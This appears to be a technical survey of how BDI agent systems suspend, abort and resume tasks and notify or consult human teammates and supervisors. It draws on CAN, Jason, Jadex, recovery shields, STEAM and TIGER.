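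All of these operations take precedence over ordinary deliberation. On each turn of its loop, CALO handles suspending and aborting before it selects an intention or executes a step. Otherwise, the manager's approval might arrive just after Alice's instruction, and CALO could resume the clearance plan and continue work she had told it to stop.

### Two of the formal rules

Harland and colleagues express this in CAN, a small abstract language for BDI agents, so that programmers can build the same behaviour into several real systems. They label each task, meaning a goal or a plan, with an identifier *v*, and rewrite the agent's program so that each step of *v* waits until *v* is "ready". A task is ready if the agent has neither suspended it nor marked it for suspending or aborting. A second process runs alongside each plan and watches for signals to suspend or resume it.

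The agent runs the suspend method of *v* when the following condition, SC(*v*), is true:

SC(*v*) ≡ (suspend(*v*) ∨ suspended(parent(*v*))) ∧ pause(*v*).

The symbol ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". The rule requires that *v* is due for a pause and that the agent has either decided to suspend *v* itself or already suspended the parent of *v*. When Alice shelves her submission, nobody mentions the clearance goal. That goal is due for a pause because a task above it is, but the agent can suspend it only once the submission plan has the suspended tag, so the parent is suspended before the child.

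The condition for running an abort method is

AC(*v*) ≡ to_abort(*v*) ∧ ¬∃*v′* (*v* = parent(*v′*) ∧ active(*v′*)).

The symbols ¬∃ mean "there is no". The agent runs the abort method of *v* when it has marked *v* for aborting and no child of *v* is still active. The submission plan has two active children when Alice gives up on the conference, so CALO cannot cancel the paper number until neither child is active.

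Harland and colleagues tried out the rules in a Prolog prototype of about 1,100 lines, running the normal case and five variations. They left proofs of the rules' general properties for later work. One printed run departs from the design. When Alice suspends the submission, CALO cancels the paper number as well as the clearance request, although the submission plan has no suspend method. When she resumes it, CALO goes straight back to waiting without sending a new request.

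CALO still submits the paper in this run because the test input includes an approval from the manager. In a real office, CALO would be waiting for the answer to a question it had withdrawn, and any paper it submitted would have a cancelled number. The article's list of methods and its worked explanation both include the new request, so the error is probably in the prototype or in the printed summary of the run.

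### Resuming as a fresh decision

When an agent suspends a task, it can attach a condition for resuming it. For Alice's paper, the condition might be that she has finished her other job. Harland and colleagues argue that the agent should still not resume automatically when the condition comes true. There may be no money left for travel, in which case the agent should abort the submission. Or a more important goal may be ready to resume at the same moment, and the submission may have to stay suspended. The agent chose the condition when it suspended the task, so the condition covers only the obstacle that existed then.

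*Operational Behaviour for Executing, Suspending, and Aborting Goals in BDI Agent Systems*, an earlier paper by Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, gives an example of this in which three robots are searching for survivors of an air crash. One of them, Alpha, suspends its search to help another carry a survivor to the base. Once they get there, Alpha no longer has that reason to suspend its search. But it has 30 minutes of battery left and would need at least 15 to reach the area it was searching, so it recharges first. If the trip back to the base took just as long, resuming at once would have left no time to search.

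In the 2008 version, when a suspended task's condition is true, the agent considers the task in its next round of deliberation. The agent may then resume the task, leave it suspended on a different condition, abort it, or start something else. It resumes the task by default, so a designer who wants it to consider the alternatives has to program that. The formal rules don't include this part of the design, and both the 2008 paper and the later article leave such conditions to future work. In the article, a suspended task resumes when the agent raises a resume signal.

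The rules do include a narrower check. Besides its context condition, a plan can have an in-condition, which must stay true while the plan is in progress. If the in-condition is false when the agent is about to resume the plan, the agent aborts the plan and looks for another way to reach the goal. By default, it doesn't recheck the context condition, which it uses only to choose a plan. The programmer therefore has to specify as an in-condition anything that must still be true when the plan resumes. Suppose the delivery robot suspends a trip to recharge, and somebody closes the fire door in the meantime. If "the corridor is open" is only a context condition, the robot will resume its old route and find the door closed. If it is an in-condition, the robot will look for another route before it sets off.

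### What Jason and Jadex offer

Jason, Jadex and GORITE have more basic support for suspension. According to Harland and colleagues, none of the three lets a programmer attach suspend or resume methods to a plan. Aborting a goal in Jason or Jadex only drops it, unless the programmer writes the clean-up separately.

A Jason program can suspend a named goal, which halts every intention pursuing it, or suspend only the intention currently running. Jason's *Class resume* describes the command that resumes a suspended goal and produces an internal event recording that it has resumed. Suspending a goal produces a similar event. A programmer could presumably write plans that react to these events, one to send the manager a cancellation and another to send the new request, but would then have to put parents and children in the right order by hand.

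Jadex automatically suspends a goal when its context becomes false and, as Thangarajah and colleagues explain, terminates all the goal's plans and subgoals. When the context becomes true again, the goal returns as an option that the agent can choose to pursue. Jadex therefore treats resumption as a new decision, but the agent loses the progress it had already made. That would hardly matter for the clearance request, which CALO has to send again anyway, but it would matter for a long form that CALO had half filled in.

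Harland and colleagues object that an agent may have reasons to suspend a goal even though its context still holds. Needing a fact from somebody is one such reason. A Jadex programmer could handle this case by adding the condition "no question about this goal is awaiting an answer" to the context, but Jadex would then discard the plan every time the agent asked a question.

### A help request in the same machinery

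Harland and colleagues do not discuss how an agent should ask for help, so applying their methods to a help request goes beyond their article. The clearance request in their example is a help request, but CALO does not decide whether to send it. The request is an ordinary step of the plan, so CALO sends it every time.

While CALO waits for the manager to respond, it delays the next step of the clearance plan but keeps the plan active and goes on tracking the paper, so it doesn't suspend anything. Waiting like this is enough if the programmer can foresee the question and the answer comes reasonably soon. Suspending is more useful when a question comes up unexpectedly, or when the wait may be long and the agent is holding something it should release.

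Suppose the clearance form asks whether the paper uses customer data. CALO cannot tell from the abstract, and Alice is in meetings until the evening. CALO sends her the question and suspends the clearance goal. It should also hold back any other step that depends on her answer, or that would be hard to reverse if the answer is unfavorable. It can keep tracking the paper, which is harmless either way. It does not need to suspend the submission separately, because the plan already places that after clearance. If CALO also intends to book Alice's flight, it can compare fares but should not buy a non-refundable ticket, since a paper that uses customer data may never get clearance.

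In Jason, if a program asks the user a question through an ordinary built-in action, the whole agent stops until the user replies. The manual page for concurrent actions in Jason describes an alternative that suspends only the intention containing the question. The first would stop CALO from tracking the paper, and the second would let it buy the ticket. CALO's programmer would have to use the second and suspend the purchase separately.

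The suspend method also has to distinguish between a pause to wait for an answer, which must leave the question open, and a pause because nobody currently needs the answer. In the article, suspending the clearance plan cancels the request to the manager, which is right if Alice has shelved the paper. But suppose the manager needs a fortnight to decide, and CALO suspends the plan to avoid holding resources in the meantime. The same method would then withdraw the question that CALO was waiting to have answered. Since a suspend method can be any program, it could make this distinction, but only if the agent had recorded why it was pausing. The suspend signal in the formal rules identifies the task but doesn't include a reason.

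An agent should also withdraw a question when a change in a related task makes the answer useless. If Alice finds a fatal flaw in her results and stops writing, she no longer needs the manager's clearance. Harland and colleagues' rules do not make CALO abort the clearance goal in that case. Harland and colleagues list this as future work, even though *Aborting Tasks in BDI Agents* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2007), which contains an earlier version of Alice's example, had included it. The feature is worth having in an agent that often asks people questions, because otherwise the manager may spend an afternoon on an abandoned paper.

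To resume the clearance goal when Alice has answered, the agent must be able to match answers to questions. In the article's rules, a favourable response from the manager gives CALO two beliefs, that it has a response and that the response is positive. Neither belief identifies the request, and CALO can acquire both while the goal is suspended. Suppose the manager approves the first request a minute before reading the cancellation. The plan stays suspended, but CALO now believes that the response is positive, which is the test for having obtained clearance. When Alice later resumes the submission, CALO would accept the old approval by the printed rules, perhaps before sending the new request, although the company's policy does not let suspended work hold a clearance. Numbering each request and including the number in the reply would prevent this.

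CALO should also reconsider the goal if it learns the answer another way, such as from a draft in which Alice describes her data. Like the waiting platoon, it needs a time limit.

Sometimes the answer will come too late for the plan to work. Suppose CALO has suspended the whole submission, the deadline is Wednesday, and Alice answers on Thursday. In the article, missing the deadline is a failure condition of the submission goal. But the rewritten rules test for failure only when a goal is ready, and a suspended goal is never ready. CALO would do nothing on Wednesday and would detect the failure only after Alice answered and it tried to resume.

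An in-condition works differently, because the agent aborts a plan when its in-condition becomes false, even if the plan is suspended. A designer should therefore make "the deadline has not passed" an in-condition of any plan that may have to wait for a person. CALO would then abort the plan on Wednesday, and an abort method could withdraw the question before Alice spent time on it.

An answer can also become outdated even if the plan has not. Alice may reply on Monday that the paper contains no customer data, then add some on Wednesday. The plan for obtaining clearance is still usable, so an in-condition about the deadline would not detect the change. CALO would have to store the answer with the version of the draft it referred to, and check whether the draft has changed before relying on the answer. How strict that check should be is a matter of judgement, since an agent that asked again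 after every minor correction would soon annoy its user.

### Shields that pause an intention

An agent can also pause automatically when a monitor detects that carrying on would break a rule. *Reliable Intention Selection in BDI Agents with Recovery Shields* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2025) adds such monitors to agents written in AgentSpeak(L), the abstract language that Jason implements. The programmer attaches a "safety shield" to a plan. The shield contains a formula in linear temporal logic, which describes the order of events with operators such as "always", "next" and "eventually". Here, an event is the addition or removal of a belief or goal. In an earlier version, violating the formula made the plan fail. Now the agent suspends the intention instead, so that a temporary problem does not make it lose the goal.

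The case study has three programs, which play a human, a personal assistant and a dentist. The human program asks the assistant to book the dentist for 15:00. While the booking plan is running, its shield requires that the assistant never add the belief that 15:00 is blocked. A second later, the human program reports that 15:00 is blocked, simulating a friend's suggestion to go to the cinema, and the assistant suspends the booking.

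The system then builds a "recovery shield", a second formula that specifies when the booking may resume. It finds the first point in the record of events where the safety formula was broken, and requires the opposite of every event from then on to happen eventually. The agent must therefore remove any belief it added and add back any it removed. For the dentist booking, it must remove the belief that 15:00 is blocked. Five seconds after blocking the time, the human program unblocks it, as if the friend had cancelled, and the assistant resumes and completes the booking.

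The assistant resumes suspended intentions automatically, contrary to what Harland and colleagues recommend. As a safeguard, Ferrando and Cardoso's system updates the safety shield's record with everything that happened during the pause, so that the shield can detect any new breach and suspend the intention again. This would catch a second blocked appointment, but not a change of mind about seeing the dentist.

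It also seems to conflict with the case study. The safety formula requires that a certain event never happen, and on the usual reading of the logic, a record that contains the event violates the formula permanently. So the shield should suspend the booking again as soon as it resumes. Ferrando and Cardoso claim that satisfying the recovery formula restores the original property, but they omit the proofs for lack of space. Their working program presumably restarts the monitor or clears its record.

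The shields have no counterpart to a suspend method, which matters even in this small example. The first step of the booking plan sends the request to the dentist, and the human program blocks the time about a second later. The dentist has probably received the request by then and may well confirm it while the assistant's intention is suspended. If the friend had not cancelled, the human would have had a dental appointment during the film. CALO would have used its suspend method to tell the dentist to hold off.

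The case study is the only evaluation. It shows that the method can run on JaCaMo, a platform that combines Jason agents with a programmable environment, but Ferrando and Cardoso did not measure how much the monitoring slows an agent down or how often suspended intentions recover. They assume that the agent can observe every relevant event. They also warn that a suitable recovery formula may not exist, and that the one the system builds may require more than is necessary. For instance, if the assistant happened to learn, between the breach and the suspension, that it was raining, the booking would have to wait until the assistant dropped that belief too.

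This kind of pause suits obstacles that are likely to clear by themselves, since it takes none of the user's time. But if the friend never cancels, the assistant will wait forever, even though it could have resolved the conflict by asking the user to choose between the dentist and the cinema.

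## A drone that notifies its human teammate without waiting for an answer

An agent sometimes has to tell a person something that needs no reply. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2021) describes a person and a drone that survey a site together. The drone photographs the ground and picks up objects, while the person interprets what it sends back. She needs to know that the drone has finished an area before she analyses it, and to hear promptly if its engine fails. The drone doesn't have to stop and wait for her in either case.

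Archibald and colleagues make the drone observable (a person can look up the state of its tasks) and attention-directing (it can flag particular states to that person). They add both abilities to CAN, the abstract BDI language in which Harland and colleagues wrote their rules for suspending and aborting tasks.

### From engine failure to GPS position

The drone's task is to retrieve an object, and its plan library holds five plans. Three are usable only while the drone believes that its engine and sensor both work. In each of these, it takes off, flies to the destination and picks up the object, and only the flight path differs. The other two plans are for returning to base if the sensor is faulty and for landing and parking if the engine is faulty.

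Suppose the engine starts to fail while the drone is flying the first path. The subgoal of reaching the destination has a failure condition, which becomes true as soon as the drone believes its engine or sensor is faulty. The subgoal then fails, and so does the plan. The drone returns to the retrieval task and looks for another plan. The other two flight paths also need a working engine, and the sensor is fine, so the drone lands and parks, and now believes it has parked.

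Somebody has to fetch it, but the parking plan has no step for telling anyone. The message comes from a motivation library, a list of rules that Archibald and colleagues borrow from an earlier BDI language by Sardina and Padgham. Each rule has the form

ψ ⇝ ⟨*e*, *I*⟩,

where ψ is a state of the world, *e* is an event and *I* is an identifier for it. In words, when the agent believes ψ, it adopts *e* as a new task, unless it has already done so. The drone has one such rule. When it believes that it has parked, it adopts an event called e_parked, and its only plan for that event is to send its GPS coordinates to the human teammate.

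In the formal version, *B* is the agent's beliefs and Γ is its current intentions. If *B* ⊨ ψ (ψ follows from the beliefs) and ⟨*e*, *I*⟩ ∉ Γ (the agent does not already have this intention), the agent adds ⟨*e*, *I*⟩ to Γ and records the event as active.

Archibald and colleagues explain that the agent adopts an event only if it has not adopted it before, but the formula checks only the agent's current intentions. After the drone has sent its position, that intention is no longer in Γ and the drone is still parked, so the formula, read literally, would make the drone keep resending its position until somebody moved it. Checking the record of past events instead would limit it to one message. Repeated messages might be useful over a bad radio link, but the designer should choose them deliberately.

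Many BDI languages can already start a plan when a belief changes. Archibald and colleagues prefer motivation rules because a designer can revise them without touching the plans. Several rules can also share one condition, so parking could also switch on a beacon and warn other drones. In *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2020) make a similar objection to plans that a belief triggers directly. If thirst triggers the plan for making tea, the agent cannot reuse that plan to make tea for another reason, and the running intention has no record of what it is for. A motivation rule makes the plan reusable but only partly records its purpose, since the drone has an event called e_parked but no goal that somebody should collect it.

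### Status labels and progress estimates

In the original version of CAN, an agent discards any intention that can't take another step, whether it has finished or failed. A person watching would see only that the task had disappeared. Archibald and colleagues therefore give each external event one of four labels. An event is "pending" before the agent takes it up, "active" while the agent works on it, and finally "success" or "failure". The event and the intention that serves it have the same identifier, so a person can trace one to the other.

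The agent also estimates its progress. Before the agent starts, a program lists every possible route, or trace, through the agent's plans. Each trace contains the event, the chosen plan and the plan's actions in order. The estimate is the position of the agent's latest step in the trace divided by the trace's length.

In the paper's example, an event *e*₁ has two plans. Plan *P*₁ has actions *a*₁ and *a*₂, and plan *P*₂ has actions *a*₃, *a*₄ and *a*₅. An agent that chooses *P*₁ and reaches *a*₁ is at the third of four entries, so its progress is 75 per cent (3/4). If *a*₁ then fails and the agent switches to *P*₂, it is at the second of five entries, and its progress drops to 40 per cent (2/5).

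A teammate can see from the drop that something went wrong and that she will have to wait longer. The task's label does not show this, because the task is still active. The percentages are less reliable, though. An agent that has just switched to *P*₂ is already at 40 per cent before it performs any of the plan's actions, because the event and the choice of plan count as steps. Every action also counts the same, however long it takes. The drone's whole flight to the destination is one action, so the estimate would not change for most of the journey.

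Archibald and colleagues acknowledge that actions take different amounts of time, and in the slides for their talk they suggest attaching time units to the steps. They also cover an agent that has not yet chosen a plan. If its two possible traces have four and three entries, the agent divides its position, 1, by the average length, 3.5, which gives about 29 per cent.

A more serious problem is that the retrieval task gets the label "success" and a progress of 100 per cent once the drone has parked, even though the object is still where it was. This happens because parking is one of the drone's plans for the retrieval task and, by the printed rules, an event succeeds when the agent completes a plan for it. A teammate who looked only at the status display would expect a delivery, and her only hint of a problem would be the GPS message. The designer could avoid this by making parking a separate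 task that a motivation rule starts when the engine fails. The retrieval task would then have no usable plan left and would correctly fail.

### What the model checker verified

Archibald and colleagues encoded the language in bigraphs, Robin Milner's mathematical notation for systems whose parts can be nested and linked. They used a toolkit called BigraphER to generate the states that the drone's program can reach. The resulting model had 44 states and 44 transitions, and all the properties they checked held.

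Three of the properties concern the labels. An intention that is making progress never belongs to a pending event. If an intention finishes, its event eventually succeeds. If an intention gets stuck before it finishes, its event eventually fails. The researchers write the property about finishing as

**A**[φ₁ ⇒ **F**(φ₂ ∧ ¬φ₄)],

where φ₁ means that the intention is complete, φ₂ that its event has the label "success" and φ₄ that its event has the label "failure". **A** means "along every path" and **F** means "eventually". For the progress estimate, they checked that there is always a path on which it matches the true position in the trace. For the notification, they checked that if the drone believes it has parked, it eventually adopts e_parked.

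Checking the whole model is stronger evidence than a few successful runs because it covers every path in the model. But the properties are about bookkeeping. The finishing property holds for the drone in the field, which is why the retrieval counts as a success. The notification property is satisfied once the drone adopts the event, so it doesn't cover whether a message arrives or anyone reads it. No people took part in the evaluation. Archibald and colleagues leave a survey of what people most need to see for future work, and their slides call the work preliminary.

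### What would make it a help request

The drone's message is a notification in the terms used here, although the drone does need a person's help to get home. The intention that sends the coordinates has no other steps, and the retrieval intention has already ended, so no intention waits for a reply. The drone would do the same if nobody read the message. This is reasonable because the drone is safely on the ground and has nothing left to decide.

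Suppose instead that the engine is overheating but should last another five minutes. The drone could land in the nearest field or try to reach the base. Its teammate knows whether the field is flooded, so the drone would do better to ask her before choosing.

Archibald and colleagues' agent could not wait for an answer just by adding this question to a plan, because it treats any unfinished intention that cannot take a step as failed and removes it. GORITE's executor returns to a blocked goal later, but this agent would discard the landing decision while the teammate was typing. It would need a fifth label, such as "waiting", an exception to the rule that removes stuck intentions, and a plan step that uses the reply to choose where to land. The question would also need a number and a time limit, as CALO's questions do. The limit here would be well under five minutes, after which the drone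 would probably land in the field.

Bordini and colleagues show how a BDI plan can contain this sort of wait. In their example, one agent offers a task to others, collects bids and awards the contract. It stops collecting bids when every agent has answered or four seconds have passed. It reacts to bids only while pursuing the subgoal of collecting them, so it does not waste time considering plans for bids before it has finished announcing the task.

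The same arrangement has a drawback when the teammate is a person. If she answers "the field is flooded" just after the time limit, the drone has no active plan for responding, although it may still be high enough to turn away. The designer should let late answers update the drone's beliefs, so that a landing plan can take them into account.

### Why a teammate has to speak up

The drone's designer wrote a rule for parking but none for a faulty sensor, so a drone with a faulty sensor flies back to base without the object and sends no message. The designer could add a rule for each omission as it is discovered. The theory of joint intentions is more general: an agent needs to inform its teammate because they share a goal.

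*Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) distinguishes a convoy, whose drivers act together, from ordinary traffic, whose drivers only coordinate through signs and rules. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) examines what holds a convoy together, using the example of two drivers, one of whom leads until the other knows the way home.

Suppose each driver intends only to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this. If the leader realises that he doesn't know where the follower lives, he has to give up his intention and is free to speed away. If the follower recognises his street, he can pull over to enjoy the view. Even if neither happens, the leader may see the follower stop with engine trouble and conclude that the follower now knows the way. The follower may anticipate this and be afraid to stop. So the convoy can break up even though both drivers are considerate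 and have the right intentions.

Levesque and colleagues base their solution on mutual belief, which two agents have when both believe something, both believe that both believe it, and so on without end. They first try treating the pair as a single agent that keeps a goal *p* until its members mutually believe that *p* is true or can never be true. This fails when one member privately discovers that *p* is impossible. That member can no longer have *p* as a goal, but its partner doesn't know this, so the pair would have to keep a goal that one of them has lost.

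They therefore define a weaker attitude. An agent *x* has a weak goal *p* towards a partner *y* if one of the following is true:

- *x* believes that *p* is not yet true and wants it to become true.
- *x* believes that *p* is true and wants this to become mutually believed.
- *x* believes that *p* can never be true and wants this to become mutually believed.

The joint persistent goal of *x* and *y* to achieve *p* is then

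JPG(*x*, *y*, *p*, *q*) ≡ MB(¬*p*) ∧ MG(*p*) ∧ UNTIL[MB(*p*) ∨ MB(□¬*p*) ∨ MB(¬*q*)] WMG(*p*).

MB stands for mutual belief, and □¬*p* means that *p* will never be true. MG(*p*) means that the partners mutually believe they both want *p*, and WMG(*p*) means that they mutually believe they both have *p* as a weak goal. The condition *q* is the reason for having the goal, so the goal is irrelevant when *q* is false. Together, these conditions mean that the partners mutually believe that *p* is not yet true and that they both want it. They continue to mutually believe that they each have at least the weak goal until they mutually believe that *p* is achieved, impossible or irrelevant.

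A member who privately discovers that *p* is achieved or impossible therefore drops the goal of achieving it but commits to making the discovery mutually believed. Tambe's later version of the weak goal also covers a discovery that *p* has become irrelevant. In the convoy, the follower who recognises his street has to signal before he turns off.

If the drone and its teammate had a joint persistent goal of retrieving the object, the drone would have to tell her if a faulty sensor made this impossible, even without a special rule. After the engine failure, it would likewise have to tell her that the retrieval was over, not just give her coordinates. They must also understand the shared goal in the same way. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) describes plans as a form of joint commitment but cautions that writing a goal down does not ensure that everyone interprets it compatibly.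 For example, the drone's program counts parking as a way of completing a retrieval, but a person would not.

### A duty without a price

The definition includes neither the effort of sending a message nor how much the partner gains from it. Under a joint commitment, a follower has to signal his arrival even if he expects the leader to notice his absence soon anyway and thinks signalling isn't worth the trouble. The commitment is to reach mutual belief, so he could skip the signal only if both of them could already see that he had arrived.

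Levesque and colleagues give two reasons why it is rational to accept such a duty. Each member can keep working without constantly checking on his partner, because he knows his partner will tell him if the work becomes pointless. And if members quit whenever they became uncertain about one another, the joint effort would collapse and both would lose, much as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players who each protect themselves do worse than if both had cooperated. The duty also makes silence informative. As long as the follower has not signalled, the leader can assume that the follower is still behind him. If the follower signalled only when he thought it worthwhile, the leader could not tell whether silence meant that nothing had changed or that the follower had thought the news too minor to report.

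The duty to notify covers only what an agent has concluded, and an agent that needs help is often still unsure. The delivery robot at the fire door, for example, does not know whether its delivery is impossible. The definition does not require the robot to report anything until it reaches a conclusion, and includes no general duty to ask for help.

Levesque and colleagues also assume that the partners can always reach mutual belief, which is a strong assumption for a drone with a weak radio. The drone doesn't know whether its message arrived unless the teammate acknowledges it, and she then doesn't know whether her acknowledgement arrived. However many more acknowledgements they exchange, the sender of the last one doesn't know whether it arrived.

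Friedenberg and Halpern (2023), in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, show that joint action can require less than full mutual belief. In their example, a general lays traps behind an enemy camp and has to move on, leaving a soldier to inform a second general, who will arrive the next day. Before he arrives, a false report convinces the first general that he has been captured. He then arrives, hears about the traps, attacks and wins. The two generals defeated the enemy together, although they never both believed in the plan at the same time. Each only needed the right beliefs about the other when acting, which Friedenberg and Halpern call action-stamped common belief. Full mutual belief is still necessary when the actions have to be simultaneous.

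This makes notification more practical in a team that includes a person. After the drone parks, the teammate only needs to read its message before she sets out to collect the drone or starts any other work that depends on the object.

### How STEAM limits its messages

In *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, Tambe (1997) applied joint intentions to simulated helicopter pilots in military training exercises. The pilots had earlier relied on hand-written coordination plans, which failed in several ways in 1995 and 1996. One commander finished a fight and flew home, leaving the company at the battle position. Another pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle without telling the others, so the company planned a needless detour around it. A scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report.

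Tambe's system, STEAM, added 283 general rules for teamwork. Before a joint activity, the leader broadcasts a request and waits for every member to confirm, repeating the request if a time limit passes. To end the activity, a pilot has to update the team's common record, normally by broadcasting the reason. A pilot that spots a tank on the route announces that the flight plan is over and adds the tank's position and direction, which the others need to evade it too.

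The duty to inform would not have helped when the scout crashed, because the scout could no longer send messages. STEAM's pilots therefore also monitor one another. If they see that the only scout is gone and nobody can replace it, they conclude that the mission has failed and return to base. The drone's teammate would need a similar way to monitor the drone, because it reports its position only after it has parked, and she would hear nothing if it crashed first.

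Broadcasting everything would overload the radio and might reveal the company to the enemy, so each pilot weighs a message before sending it. Let *B* be the team's reward for ending the activity, *C*c the cost of the message, τ the probability that the teammates do not already know the news, and *C*mt the penalty if they end the activity out of step. With a message, the expected result is *B* − *C*c. Without one, it is *B* − τ*C*mt. The pilot therefore sends the message only if

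τ*C*mt > *C*c.

Suppose a team loses 100 points for being poorly coordinated and 5 for sending a message. A pilot should then speak up whenever the chance that the others don't know exceeds one in twenty. STEAM itself uses only the values low, medium and high. In good visibility, the pilots do not announce that they have reached a waypoint, because the others have probably noticed and little harm follows if they haven't. They do announce an enemy tank, even though the others have probably seen it, because the harm would be great if they hadn't.

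Tambe argues that this does not necessarily violate joint intentions, which require mutual belief rather than communication. The argument is convincing when a pilot stays silent because the others can see for themselves, but less so when the pilot stays silent because a misunderstanding would do little harm. In that case the pilot accepts that some teammates may not know, and the duty to inform them depends on the expected harm.

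To measure the effect, Tambe compared three versions of a four-pilot team under six conditions, which varied the cost of messages, the visibility, the sharing of radio channels and the demands of the mission. The "balanced" team used the full rule. The "cautious" team sent every message, and the "reckless" team sent one only when the penalty for silence was high. (A cautious agent in the Tileworld, by contrast, was one that kept reconsidering its plans.)

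| Team | Messages | Result in the six conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Fewer when messages cost more, more in poor visibility | Completed the mission in all six |
| Cautious | 10 to 20 times as many as the balanced team | Completed the mission in all six |
| Reckless | Fewest | Failed to complete its basic mission |

In the normal condition, the reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position. The others very probably did not know what the missing message would have told them, but the penalty for silence was only medium, so the team never sent it. The cautious team's messages became a burden as teams grew, and its simulation could not run in real time with more than six pilots.

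The results were less clear-cut in a second set of missions, in which helicopters escorted troop transports. The reckless team managed with only one or two messages, far fewer than the balanced team sent. Tambe takes this as a sign that his rule could be more selective. But when he made the transports arrive late, the reckless team performed badly, while the balanced team still coped.

These trials are good evidence that a team can drop most of its messages without failing, and that choosing which ones to drop by the size of the penalty alone is dangerous. They are weaker evidence for the exact rule, because a team that broadcasts everything is easy to improve on and Tambe did not test simpler ways of choosing messages. The rule also depends on estimates. STEAM assumes that pilots in the same place see the same things, and the designer has to supply the costs.

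Tambe extended the rule to cases in which a pilot is unsure whether the news matters. Let δ be the probability that an event really does end the joint activity, and *C*n the nuisance of a false alarm. A pilot should announce the end only if

δτ*C*mt > *C*c + (1 − δ)*C*n.

With the same costs as before, suppose the pilot sees a distant tank that the others certainly have not seen. The chance that it blocks the route is 30 per cent, and a false alarm costs 60. Silence has an expected cost of 30, and announcing the end of the plan has an expected cost of 5 + 42 = 47, so the pilot should not announce it. For such cases, STEAM has another kind of message that reports only a threat to the activity. This message has a smaller benefit but no nuisance cost, because it does not make anyone abandon the plan.

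A threat message lets an agent report a doubt, which the original duty to inform did not cover. It would suit the drone with the overheating engine if its teammate were busy, since she could look up the field if she had time and the drone would not depend on her doing so. Tambe assumed that such a message causes no nuisance, but his agents were simulated pilots. A human teammate who receives a dozen reports of possible trouble has to read each one to find out whether it matters, so a designer would have to set *C*n above zero and count the teammate's attention in *C*c.

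## Agents that ask because a supervisor's rule requires it

Tambe's pilots decided for themselves whether a message was worth sending, using costs and probabilities that their designer had to supply. A supervisor can avoid the need for such estimates by telling her agents in advance which matters to bring to her. *Directing Agent Communities* (Myers and Morley, 2001) describes a framework for this, built at SRI International. The supervisor assigns tasks to a group of agents, adds guidance on how to carry them out, and can change the guidance while they work. Myers and Morley call this directability.

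The agents run on the Procedural Reasoning System, an early BDI system that could suspend intentions. In the prototype, TIGER, they take part in a relief effort after a simulated hurricane in Central America. Trucks and helicopters survey roads, bridges and towns, and sometimes help with evacuations and medical emergencies. Each vehicle has its own agent, which works on at most one task at a time. A coordinator agent assigns free vehicles to incoming tasks, which have priorities from 0 to 10. One human supervisor oversees all the agents and cannot manage every vehicle in detail.

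### Permission and consultation

A TIGER agent makes three kinds of decision: whether to respond to a new goal or event, which usable plan to choose, and how to fill in the plan's details, such as where to set up a base. Myers and Morley define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which it may make these decisions on its own. By default it may make all of them, and each rule about autonomy takes some away.

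A permission requirement states when an agent must get the supervisor's approval before it carries out an action it has already chosen, as in "Obtain permission before abandoning survey tasks with Priority > 3." A consultation requirement states which decisions the agent must leave to the supervisor, as in "Consult when selecting locations for staging bases."

A program can apply such rules only if somebody has labeled the plans. A label might record that a plan abandons the current task, or that one of its blanks is for a staging base. Each rule has two parts. The first, the agent context, describes the agent's beliefs, its goal and what it is currently doing, and the second specifies which actions or decisions the rule covers. For example, Myers and Morley translate a rule about surveys requested by the operations manager into a context (the agent has a survey goal from that manager) and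 a class of actions (any plan labeled "Abandon", if the current task is a survey).

The formal version of the staging-base rule adds to its context the condition that the agent believes it is in radio contact. An agent that is out of contact therefore chooses the base itself instead of waiting for the supervisor, so she has prevented part of the delay in advance. The rule doesn't cover the case where she is in contact but too busy to answer.

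The formal language cannot express every rule that Myers and Morley want a supervisor to be able to write. For example, "consult when determining a response to survey task failure" is about which plan to choose, but their formal consultation requirements cover only the blanks in a plan.

### A question from a truck

Suppose the rule about surveys above priority 3 is in force, and a truck is carrying out a priority 5 survey of a flooded town. The coordinator passes on news of a medical emergency with twelve casualties. At the start of its next cycle, the truck's agent takes in the news and finds three usable plans, which it ranks in this order: abandon the survey and go to the casualties, postpone the survey and go, then ignore the emergency.

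An ordinary BDI agent would now adopt the first plan as an intention. In TIGER, plans that control the choice of other plans first check that plan against the permission requirements. The plan has the label "Abandon" and the current task is a survey with a priority above 3, so the agent has to ask the supervisor. If she agrees, the truck abandons the survey and leaves. If she refuses, the agent checks the next plan on its list, and continues until it finds one it may carry out or has none left.

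In this example, the next plan is to postpone the survey. The rule doesn't cover postponing, so the truck drives to the emergency anyway. A supervisor who refused because she needed the survey finished by noon would be surprised, since her refusal ruled out only one plan and the agent had no record of her reason. To prevent this, she would need a second rule about postponing, or the agent would have to say in its question what the truck would do if she refused.

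The agent has paused its choice of a new plan, but not necessarily the survey. Myers and Morley do not specify whether the truck keeps surveying while it waits, or how long it should wait. Continuing the survey seems sensible, but the casualties may not be able to wait long for the supervisor.

A time limit on waiting for an answer would be easier to add here than for the platoon that has just found the enemy. Myers and Morley assume that a human's guidance adapts their agents' behaviour to her preferences and can draw on her wider knowledge, but that the agents could do all their work without her. So the truck always has something reasonable to do if no answer comes. After two minutes, for instance, it could adopt the highest-ranked plan that needs no permission, which here means postponing the survey.

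### Whose decision it is to stop

The truck's question falls between a user-initiated and an agent-initiated pause. The supervisor decided beforehand that the agent must ask before abandoning an important survey, and the agent recognised the situation when it arose. Because of the rule, she only had to foresee that the situation might arise, and did not have to be watching the truck at that moment to halt it herself.

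The agent determines only that a rule applies, whereas requirement R5 of Noorunnisa and colleagues would have it judge that it needs help. Their platoon worked in much the same way as TIGER, but a programmer had built its trigger into the code, while TIGER's supervisor can write her own triggers and change them during the relief effort.

Changing a supervisor's rules is a form of adjustable autonomy. Falcone and Castelfranchi's *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* starts from a definition that leaves open who does the adjusting. *Adjustable Autonomy Challenges in Personal Assistant Agents*, by Maheswaran, Tambe, Myers and colleagues (2006), separates user-based from agent-based autonomy. TIGER's rules seem to be user-based, because the agent has no say in its limits.

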